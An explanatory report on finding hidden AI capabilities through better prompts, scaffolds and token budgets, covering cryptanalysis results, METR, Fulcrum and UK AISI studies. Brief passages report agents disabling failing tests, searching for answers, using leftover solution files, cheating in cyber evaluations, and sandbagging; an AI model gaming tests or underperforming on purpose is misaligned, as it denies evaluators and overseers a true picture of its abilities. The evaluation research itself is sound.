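# Tools and infrastructure for finding hidden capabilities in AI models

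## What a hidden capability is and why finding one takes work

A hidden capability, also called a latent capability, is something an AI model can do that ordinary testing has not shown. Developers and governments test models partly to judge how much they could help someone attack computer systems or misuse biology, so a test that understates a model's abilities also understates that risk. Finding what a first test missed can take better instructions, extra software, more computing power or further training of the model.

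The AI company Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a company researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had come through two years of expert review. Its designers had estimated that recovering a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. The attack needs about 2³⁸, some 67 million times fewer, though larger keys remain impractical to break. Leiden University, whose staff helped design HAWK, also reports the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

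The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures HAWK is based on, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model read the published literature, ran calculations and sent each other messages. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would make an attack possible. One copy of the model dismissed the idea as infeasible, so a test of that attempt alone would have recorded a failure, but a second copy found a way to use it.

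Anthropic's other target was AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, in a version with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. At first the model gave up, replying that such a well-studied cipher had nothing easy left to find. The researcher wrote back that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own working set-up. After a few more prompts and about a billion tokens of output, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. Neither result affects systems in use. These were not controlled experiments, and wording, set-up and working time all changed together, so the AES case shows that the model had the ability, but not which change brought it out.

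### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word or part of one. The prompt is the text someone gives the model. On its own, a model only produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools and memory and runs it in a loop. For example, the model writes a request to run a program, the scaffold runs the program and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next step. A model that works toward a goal in this way is called an agent. The token budget is the limit on how much text the model may read and write on one test task. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples, and it changes the model's parameters, while a new prompt or scaffold does not.

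A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is how often it does something unprompted. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) illustrates the difference by contrasting whether an agent can solve complex tasks with whether it refuses harmful requests. A propensity to refuse can mask a capability, because a model that refuses most tasks in a hacking test will score as if it could not hack.

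Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the common techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to break a problem into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another. The institute says such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

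METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three reasons in its guidelines for not simply testing a model as it comes. Someone may steal the model, or get it through an open release, and fine-tune it. Users of a widely available model will together try far more approaches than any evaluator. And an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with if the evaluator tries to draw the ability out.

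The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it would reach with better elicitation. If a model solves 40% of a set of tasks with a plain prompt and 65% with a good scaffold, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. It could be larger, because nobody knows how much a still better scaffold would add. *Frontier Lag* (2026) therefore treats a capability claim that doesn't specify the elicitation used as a claim about one testing configuration.

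Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, put the same problem into a formula. Classical test theory, which comes from the testing of people, treats a score as true ability plus random error. For AI models they add further terms:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the model's score on question i and θᵢ is its underlying ability to answer it. The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as how random the model's output is, g(c) is the effect of the surrounding context, and εᵢ is chance. Repeating a test averages out the chance term but not the effect of a bad prompt, which lowers the score by a similar amount every time. A precise result can therefore still underestimate the model's ability.

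### How an evaluation runs, and where it can miss something

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes one evaluation in enough detail to follow from start to finish, and the evaluators could have missed a capability at any stage.

The evaluator first chooses a threat or skill to test, in this case breaking into computer systems. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises writing down in advance what the test measures and what it excludes. Evaluators will not see anything the test excludes. The guide also warns that automatic marking draws evaluators towards skills that a machine can easily mark.

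The institute's tasks were 71 "capture the flag" exercises, ranging from novice to expert level, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. If all the tasks are too hard, a model with modest skill scores zero. A model may also misread ambiguous instructions and do good work on the wrong problem.

The evaluator then builds a scaffold, which in this case had five tools: a command line, a Python interpreter, two programs for taking software apart, and a tool for submitting the flag. A missing tool or a small programming error can make a task impossible. METR's examples include agent software that accidentally cuts off part of the task instructions before they reach the model.

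Nine models made ten attempts at each task, 6,390 in all. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, when its transcript exceeded the model's context window, or when it had used 2.5 million tokens. In a companion procedure, METR (2024) recommends a suitable token budget for each task. If the budget is too small, an attempt that would have succeeded with more tokens counts as a failure. The institute has also tested larger budgets to see how many more attempts succeed.

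Scoring a flag is simple, since a program only has to compare two strings. Open-ended answers need human markers or a judge model, which scores another model's answers against written criteria. Scoring errors can be common. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited five benchmarks for agents that operate computers and found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts it checked were wrong. Graders had rejected acceptable work in 10.7% of cases, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. Results also depend on how scores are combined. The British institute counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and the newest model from each of two developers solved 55% of tasks by that measure. Averaging over all attempts would make an ability that appears once in ten tries look almost absent.

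Evaluators read the transcripts, the full records of what the models wrote and did, after scoring the models, and what they find can overturn the scores. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explains that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. One model, B4, produced unusually long transcripts in about 30% of its runs. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were some version of a refusal, usually typed into the tool for submitting flags. The institute concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it had never attempted.

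The last stage is to fix the faults and run the test again. Dubois and colleagues did this with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, after a model scored lower than they expected. They read a few transcripts and found that the agent had declined key steps as too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some more cases but missed refusals worded differently, so they built a judge model to read whole transcripts and sort refusals by how far they had stopped the work. Such repairs can also make the score too high, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the model answers the test questions correctly has fitted the prompt to those questions. The international guide therefore suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the items and reporting results only on the rest, which the evaluator has not looked at.

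### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model can do a task if at least one combination of prompt, scaffold and budget works, so one genuine success is enough to show this. Showing that a model cannot do the task is harder because the claim covers every combination, including those nobody has tried. Formal arguments about the limits of testing start from this asymmetry.

The success does have to be genuine. Agents have searched for benchmark answers online, switched off tests they were failing, and found solution files left in the test environment. Anyone can check the HAWK result by running Anthropic's released code, which The Hacker News (2026) reports is expected to recover a HAWK-256 key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The AES attack is harder to check because it needs far too much data to carry out, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing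 themselves that it was correct.

A failed test has five possible causes.

- The model cannot do the task. METR reserves the term "real" failure for cases with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Even some of these, it adds, may come from a scaffold that is not good enough.
- The evaluator asked badly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares accuracy on the original wording of test questions with the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one rewording. The second figure is substantially higher, most of all for models of middling ability. Part of the difference may be luck, since more attempts allow more lucky guesses.
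- The model ran out of budget. An agent that checks every step with great care can use up its tokens before it finishes. Sometimes the evaluator has simply set the limit wrongly.
- The task was broken. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) sorts such faults into unclear instructions, tests that check the wrong thing, and files or software that block what the instructions ask for. If the agent would have had to guess what a hidden test wanted, the fault lies with the task.
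- The model held back. It may refuse outright, as B4 did, or give up with most of its budget unspent. It may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging and study by training models to do it.

How often the test is to blame for a failure depends heavily on the test and on which failures someone audits. *ProbeAgent* (2026) classes 95.0% of 940 agent failures as substantive and traces only 3.1% to the testing software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found far more test faults in a widely used set of programming problems. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Such faults are especially harmful to a search for hidden capabilities, because as models improve, the faulty problems make up a growing share of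 what they still fail. A low rate of software faults also doesn't rule out other causes, since a model might still succeed with another prompt or a larger budget on a task where *ProbeAgent* counts its failure as substantive.

Evaluators separate the causes of failure by changing one thing and running the test again. They can reword the question or raise the token limit. They can also run a known correct solution through the scoring software to check that the task is solvable. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) recommends running trials in batches of five and looking for what the failures share. If a task is meant to be hard for one reason but every attempt fails for another, the task needs repair. METR also sorts the causes, fixing the easy faults and leaving the rest, but it describes its categories as informed guesses that no experiment had confirmed.

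### Looking for a named capability, and for one without a name

In all of these examples, the evaluator knew what to look for. Anthropic's researcher had picked HAWK, and success had an exact definition, which was recovering a key. When evaluators know which capability they are looking for, they can direct extra effort at it and see whether another prompt or another million tokens raises the score. Experiments with better prompts, scaffolds and budgets are searches of this kind.

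Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, cite a definition under which capability evaluations cover unplanned and emerging abilities as well as planned ones. But an ability that nobody has thought of has no task or marking scheme, and a larger budget for the existing tests may never test for it. The scoring method in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates the problem. It scores a model on a concept by averaging the model's marks over all test items, weighting each item by how strongly it activates that concept inside the model. If no item activates the concept, the weights add up to zero and the score is undefined. The concept is then missing from the results, whereas a skill that the model fails at least gets a low mark that someone can question.

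Researchers looking for unnamed capabilities therefore have to create their own tasks, or provoke unusual behaviour and watch for it. Some have one model invent tests for another, while others search through prompts or alter a model's internal activity. Researchers must then decide whether an odd result is a real ability, a fluke or a mistake by the judge model, without conclusive evidence like the recovered key in the HAWK case.

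## What better prompts and scaffolds add: METR in 2024 and Fulcrum Research in 2026

Anthropic's work on AES did not establish whether the wording, the set-up or the working time brought out the attack. To separate these factors, an evaluator has to change the prompt or the scaffold while keeping the model and the tasks the same. METR ran an experiment like this in March 2024 on agents built from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that its own prompts and tools added little. Fulcrum Research, which studies how agents behave on long tasks, ran one on a newer model in June 2026. In its *Agents are under-elicited*, a short addition to the prompt and a scaffold that kept replacing the agent with a fresh copy roughly doubled the model's scores.

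### METR's agents of March 2024

METR wanted to estimate roughly how much more capable a model could become after its evaluation if the developer kept improving it or someone stole it. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, expecting the tasks to be moderately difficult for the agents of the time. Question answering and reasoning tasks made up 61% of the weighting. These included questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing the web and reading files, and from GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Coding and computer administration accounted for 36%, hacking for 2% and machine-learning research for 1%. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. METR meant this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

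METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which offered only a command line and a Python interpreter. The earliest version was the raw model, which had learned to predict text but had not gone through post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The raw model scored 5% (±2), and OpenAI's June 2023 release scored 30% (±6). METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points (the scores above are rounded), about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

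METR then kept the June 2023 model and improved the scaffold in three steps. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images. In the last version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of GPT-4 fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings picked one of them. The score rose from 30% to 38% (±6). This gain was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance in which tasks METR chose.

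Both figures have known biases. METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the raw model, so poor prompting may account for part of the 26 points. For some groups of tasks, METR kept the group only if a trial agent had some success, which can exaggerate the differences between agents of about that level. Limits on training may have lowered the measured gains, since METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public interface and never trained the model that proposed the actions on human demonstrations. The 8 points come from one team using one list of techniques. METR took them as tentative evidence that a model with competent post-training is hard to improve dramatically, but it also expected plenty of room for further gains.

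A scaffold can also lower a score. METR tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, which has the agent act, see the result and act again in a simple loop. Both did noticeably worse than METR's most basic scaffold with the same model. An evaluator who had started from AutoGPT and reached the same 38% would therefore have measured a larger elicitation gap.

### METR's procedure for elicitation

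METR published guidelines for such work the same month. The evaluator needs a development suite of tasks to experiment on and a separate test suite for the final measurement. Basic elicitation comes first. At a minimum, the model should be fine-tuned to follow instructions and use tools, and it should have room to reason in writing, a command line, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or the scaffold exist, the evaluator should use the strongest.

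The evaluator then reads the failures on the development suite and sorts them by how hard they would be to fix. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training or a software repair would remove it on almost any kind of task. Examples include refusals and giving up with plenty of the token budget left. A careful person without expert knowledge should be able to spot a spurious failure, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates the difficulty of tasks. A "trade-off" failure has an easy fix that could do harm elsewhere. For example, telling a model to look everything up would help where its answers have been guesses, but would waste tokens where it can already answer correctly. METR calls the remaining failures "real".

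The type of failure determines how the evaluator treats it on the test suite. The evaluator may fix a spurious failure and run the task again, or count the run as a success. A real failure still counts as a failure, provided the evaluator has made an honest attempt to fix such problems on the development suite. Trade-offs can be treated as spurious or real, depending on how the evaluator chose to handle them beforehand. Work on the development suite can end once the evaluator has removed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

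METR also lists warning signs. If an agent does much better on the development suite than on the test suite, the evaluator may have fitted the scaffold to the development tasks. A low success rate on easy tasks is a sign of poor elicitation. If the same agent's scores jump between 0 and 9 when it repeats a task, the instructions may be unclear or the agent may be making lucky guesses. At the end, the evaluator declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR does not ask them to prove that none exists, because another team might try a hundred strategies and within a week find one that works.

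### Stating a gain as a multiple of training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks may be a bigger or smaller improvement than eight points on a mathematics test. METR therefore compared its gains with the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a more general unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, to get the same improvement without the new prompt, tool or scaffold.

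To calculate it, a researcher trains a model with an amount of compute C, adds the enhancement and measures the new score. The researcher then estimates C′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score. In both cases the training has to make the best use of the compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is

CEG = C′ / C

In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few worked solutions, and the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google's PaLM model came in versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. On two sets of mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion version more than moving up to the 540-billion version did. Both versions had trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size. The improvement was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute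 by a factor of at least 540/62, or about 9. It needed no extra training, though each answer took up to ten times as much computing.

The prompt that produced a gain of 9 on word problems produced smaller gains on other mathematics benchmarks and a gain of more than 67 on a task of joining letters taken from words, so the smaller model does not match the larger one at everything. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had estimated gains above 5, and some above 20. The UK AI Security Institute's comparison with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute uses the same unit.

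The multiple can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which applies the measure to training methods, therefore replaces the single number with a function f(C). The better method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the older one achieves with compute C. A write-up from SaferAI's risk-assessment work concluded that existing data were too thin to forecast how such gains will grow. Researchers also cannot use the measure for abilities that appear only with a scaffold, because the calculation gives no meaningful answer when the bare model cannot do a task at all, such as running chemical experiments on robotic equipment.

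### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

Fulcrum's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* describes the task behind the 2026 experiment. An agent has to work out what kind of poem a judge model scores highly. The judge follows a hidden rubric, a list of criteria that rewards stylistic features inspired by a particular poet, such as Milton, with partial credit for each. The agent writes a prompt, a third model uses that prompt to write poems on set topics, and the judge scores them. Each scored poem uses one "label" from a fixed budget. The agent studies the scores, revises its prompt and tries again, deciding each time how many poems to have scored. When it stops, it submits one final prompt, and the judge scores poems written from that prompt on topics that were held back.

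Claude Opus 4.6 was both the agent and the judge, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the poems. Some judges are harder to please than others, so Fulcrum put their scores on a common scale:

Ŝ = (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

Here S is the judge's average score for the agent's prompt, S₀ is the score with no guidance, and S₁ is the score when the rubric is visible. A result of 0 means the agent learned nothing useful, and 1 means it did as well as if it had read the rubric. Results above 1 are possible.

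Scores in this task rise smoothly as the agent gets more labels, which makes it easier to see how the agent uses them. On their own, agents leave many labels unused. As the budget grew, they used more labels in total but a smaller share of the budget. Claude Fable 5 beat the other models at smaller budgets but did not improve at the largest one, where it scored about the same as Opus 4.6.

Fulcrum separates two factors in each run. *Efficiency* is how much the score rises for each label used. *Propensity*, which has a narrower meaning here than usual, is how much of the label budget the agent uses before it stops. Two agents can reach the same low score because one learned slowly and the other learned quickly but stopped early. A larger budget would not help the second agent, since it did not use all of the smaller one.

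With 10,000 labels available, the ordinary agent stopped after 2,600 on average, and its final prompts scored 0.47. Fulcrum's best combination of prompt and scaffold used 9,800 labels and scored 0.85. Scores also roughly doubled at budgets of 100 and 1,000 labels.

### Which changes worked

Fulcrum tried two additions to the prompt. In the first, it told the agent that the task was learnable, that some prompt would score around 9 on the judge's scale, and that an agent scoring around 4 was still far from the best result. In the second, it gave advice on strategy, such as trying very different hypotheses, inspecting the best and worst poems, and running controlled comparisons.

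The statement about learnability made a substantial difference by itself, but Fulcrum used both additions together in its main experiments. The combined prompt raised efficiency without raising propensity. With a budget of 10,000 labels, prompted agents stopped after fewer labels than unprompted ones but scored higher, and they used about 1.3 times as many tokens. When Fulcrum used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the agent with 1,000 labels, adding only the statement about learnability raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412.

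That sentence encourages the agent but also reveals what score is possible, which a researcher attacking a cipher would not know. Anthropic's researcher did not know whether an attack existed when telling the model that it was too quick to assume the problem was impossible. Fulcrum did not test whether a hopeful guess works as well as a true statement, or how many labels an agent would waste after being told that an impossible task was learnable. It did try a long, generic instruction to make a real effort, and found no benefit.

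Fulcrum's four main changes to the scaffold were meant to keep the agent working longer. In the "work harder" loop, the scaffold intercepted and saved every submission, then sent a message telling the agent to keep improving. In 13 of the 15 runs with 10,000 labels, the agent eventually wrote that it had run out of ideas or already had the best solution. It kept replying to the messages but stopped requesting labels, with more than half of its budget left on average.

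The submission gate worked similarly, except that the scaffold told the agent that final scoring would open once it had used 95% of its labels. The agents did use nearly all of them, but late in the run they sent very large batches of already tested prompts to the judge again, which used up labels and gave them little new information.

Neither method gave the agent a reason to revise its conclusion. In the loop, the agent's context already held dozens of experiments and its own conclusion that nothing better was left to find, and another message telling it to carry on added no evidence. The gate set a spending target, which the agent could meet without learning anything.

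The two scaffolds that worked best, handoff and context compaction, scored higher than the loop or the gate. Both shortened what the agent had to read. In a handoff, the scaffold shuts down the agent when it submits and starts a new one in the same workspace. The new agent receives the saved prompt, its predecessor's summary and the files of earlier results, but not the whole earlier conversation. Context compaction works within a single run. Every 40,000 tokens, the scaffold condenses the older part of the conversation and keeps about the last 5,000 tokens in full. Fulcrum suspects that the length of the context affects how much effort an agent makes, though it did not establish why.

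The extra labels might have explained the whole improvement. To check, Fulcrum tested handoffs with a budget of 1,000 labels, where agents already used nearly all of them. It ran five agents in sequence, telling each that it had only 200 labels and replacing it when those were gone, and scores still rose. With a budget of 100 labels, replacing the agent every 10 labels worked better than replacing it every 20, and both beat the prompt without handoffs.

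In the 1,000-label runs, agents with handoffs or compaction used about 2.4 times as many tokens as agents with the prompt alone. They improved at about the same rate per token, but thought for longer. With a limit on tokens instead of labels, an evaluator might have seen much less benefit.

These results complicate METR's classification of failures. METR counts stopping early as a spurious failure. It suggests that if an agent submits without checking its work, the scaffold could state how many tokens remain and remind the agent to check. The "work harder" loop and the submission gate are fixes of roughly this kind, and they worked poorly. An evaluator who had tried only those two could have concluded that 0.47 was close to the model's limit. Fulcrum also tried a more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager agent divided the budget among several others, but it brought no improvement.

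The doubling comes from one type of task and five judges. The best combination helped with all five, but Fulcrum had compared its methods on those same judges and had no separate group for testing, whereas METR had a test suite. Fulcrum calls the result an existence proof, which is about as much as the design can support.

### Why the two studies differ

Newer models do not always gain much from a different scaffold, so the three years between GPT-4's June 2023 release and Fulcrum's experiment may not explain the different results. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which their developers have optimised for their own models. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the role of chance.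 With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples, which is no better than a coin toss. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens, 32 million instead of 8 million, barely changed its time horizon.

The effect of a scaffold also depends on the type of task and the model. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark that had a fifth of the weight in METR's 2024 study. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart. At this level, Opus had a larger gap between scaffolds than either of the two smaller Claude models, although Starace had expected stronger models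 to depend less on the scaffold.

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs in which a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models caused errors. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different browsing tools, so the division of labour may not explain the whole gap. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to control costs, and the gap might be different with them on.

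On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold now makes little difference for strong models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a minimal scaffold and 77.6% with a much fuller one. Starace cites results by Pimpale and colleagues in which the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. The gap may have narrowed partly because the benchmark contains faulty tests, found by OpenAI, that leave the best models little room to improve.

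The effect of prompts also varies. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment on the same benchmark that measured each part of an improved scaffold separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, while the new system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, lowered the score by 2.3 when used alone. Fulcrum's prompt improved performance on a different task, but it also included the unusually valuable information that a much better answer existed.

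The most likely reason for the difference between METR's 8 points and Fulcrum's doubling is that Fulcrum's agents had more to gain by continuing. METR's 2024 tasks did not let an agent submit several answers and learn from each score. Success had levelled off within the token budget, so a more persistent agent could gain little. Fulcrum's agents got a score after every batch of poems and stopped, on average, with about three-quarters of the largest budget unused. Partial credit also meant that each small discovery showed in the score. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by running Fulcrum's handoffs and learnability prompt on METR's tasks.

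The two studies also provide little evidence about the capabilities that worry governments most. METR's set had two hacking tasks, one machine-learning experiment and no group of tasks devoted to biology. METR thought that easy gains might be larger for dangerous skills than for its own tasks, because OpenAI's post-training had probably focused on other things. Fulcrum expects its findings to carry over to other work that depends on exploring and testing hypotheses, but it has shown them only for prompts that produce poems. An evaluator could not use either result to work out how many points to add to a model's score on a hacking or biology test.

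## The UK AI Security Institute's experiments with larger token budgets

Fulcrum's agents often stopped with much of their budget unused. An evaluation can also make the opposite mistake and stop an agent that would have succeeded if it had kept going. The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of such limits in several studies in 2026. The broadest, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt. "Inference compute" is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. Larger budgets raised scores by more than ten percentage points on some benchmarks and by almost nothing on others.

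### Measuring every budget from one set of runs

The institute tested three versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. TerminalBench consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, a judge model marks medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The institute also reused its earlier results on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, which had a limit of 50 million tokens, and on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which had a limit of 100 million.

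All six models used the same simple scaffold. Like one of Fulcrum's scaffolds, it used context compaction, which let the agent work beyond the length of its context window. Compaction happened whenever a conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one they received a message inviting them to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. The scaffold ended the attempt if the agent submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row.

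The team ran each task under two conditions, with five attempts per model in each. In one, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct and stopped at the first correct one. On HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, it reported the points instead.

A separate experiment for every budget would have been very expensive. The team instead ran each attempt with the full budget and recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best score. The average score at any smaller budget t is then

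S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score in attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it reached that score. The last factor is 1 if κᵢ is within the budget and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of five attempts, after 0.5 million, 2 million and 8 million tokens. Its score is 20% with a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% with 5 million and 60% with 10 million.

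UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the research, calls a graph of score against token budget a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do with the scaffold used.

Because the formula counts an agent's best submission, the curve can never fall, even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When the team counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. A user who needs one final answer would therefore get worse performance than the curve shows.

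To decide whether a curve had levelled off, the team measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points and "cap" is the largest budget tested. A slope below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget counts as a plateau. For example, a model that scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.2% with 10 million has a slope of about 0.7, so it has reached a plateau.

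### How much the larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at their largest token budget with the score at a typical published budget. Many published tests of software agents limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the team estimated how many tokens its own agents would have used within those limits. Where typical budgets covered a range, the team used the top of the range. The last column below gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

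| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

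The team concluded that raising budgets beyond typical levels would improve scores little on either software benchmark, TerminalBench or SWE-Bench Pro. But TerminalBench's largest budget was only 37% above the starting point, which is the main reason the gain was small. The scores of all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro scores had come much closer to a plateau. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

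The July summary gives larger figures, about 25% for the two software benchmarks and 22% for mathematics and academic questions. These gains are measured from a budget of 1 million tokens, well below the top of the typical range for software. They are probably also relative increases, since the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 11.9 points across the full range of budgets. On FrontierMath, the average score rose 11.7 points to about 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%, which is close to the institute's 22%.

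On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In March, the institute had reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test with the older limit of 2.5 million would have counted those tasks as failures.

The Last Ones needs even longer runs. The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An earlier study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so the length of the task is uncertain. That study also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. UK AISI has found cheating in all its cyber capability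 evaluations, so these scores do not measure skill alone.

HealthBench hardly responded. Every model levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger added 0.3 points.

A plateau can also come from the scaffold. In the runs without feedback, repeated answers ended more than 90% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, so few of those agents used their whole budget. Like Fulcrum's agents, they had run out of new answers, so a higher limit would not have helped them, though a different scaffold might have.

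McFadyen and colleagues also compared newer models with older ones. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, which excludes a single lucky success. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis and solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench, though they did not always need fewer tokens. The institute added in its July summary that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

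### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can spend 10 million tokens on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 1 million each. If each short attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. But if every short attempt runs out of tokens before it can finish, the chance of success is zero and repetition does not help.

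The team tested this by dividing the same total budget among ten attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% with one attempt to 60.6% with ten. Scores rose by 6.3 points on TerminalBench, but by only 2.8 points each on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the newest models did worse when the team divided the budget. On FrontierMath, for example, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved more problems with one long attempt.

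The best way to divide a token budget among attempts also depends on the size of the budget. Ten attempts began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that program robots, found a similar pattern on its hardest set of tasks. Models that usually needed more than 40 minutes for their first success scored 5 to 24 points lower with three 40-minute sessions than with one two-hour session. Faster models did slightly better with the three short sessions.

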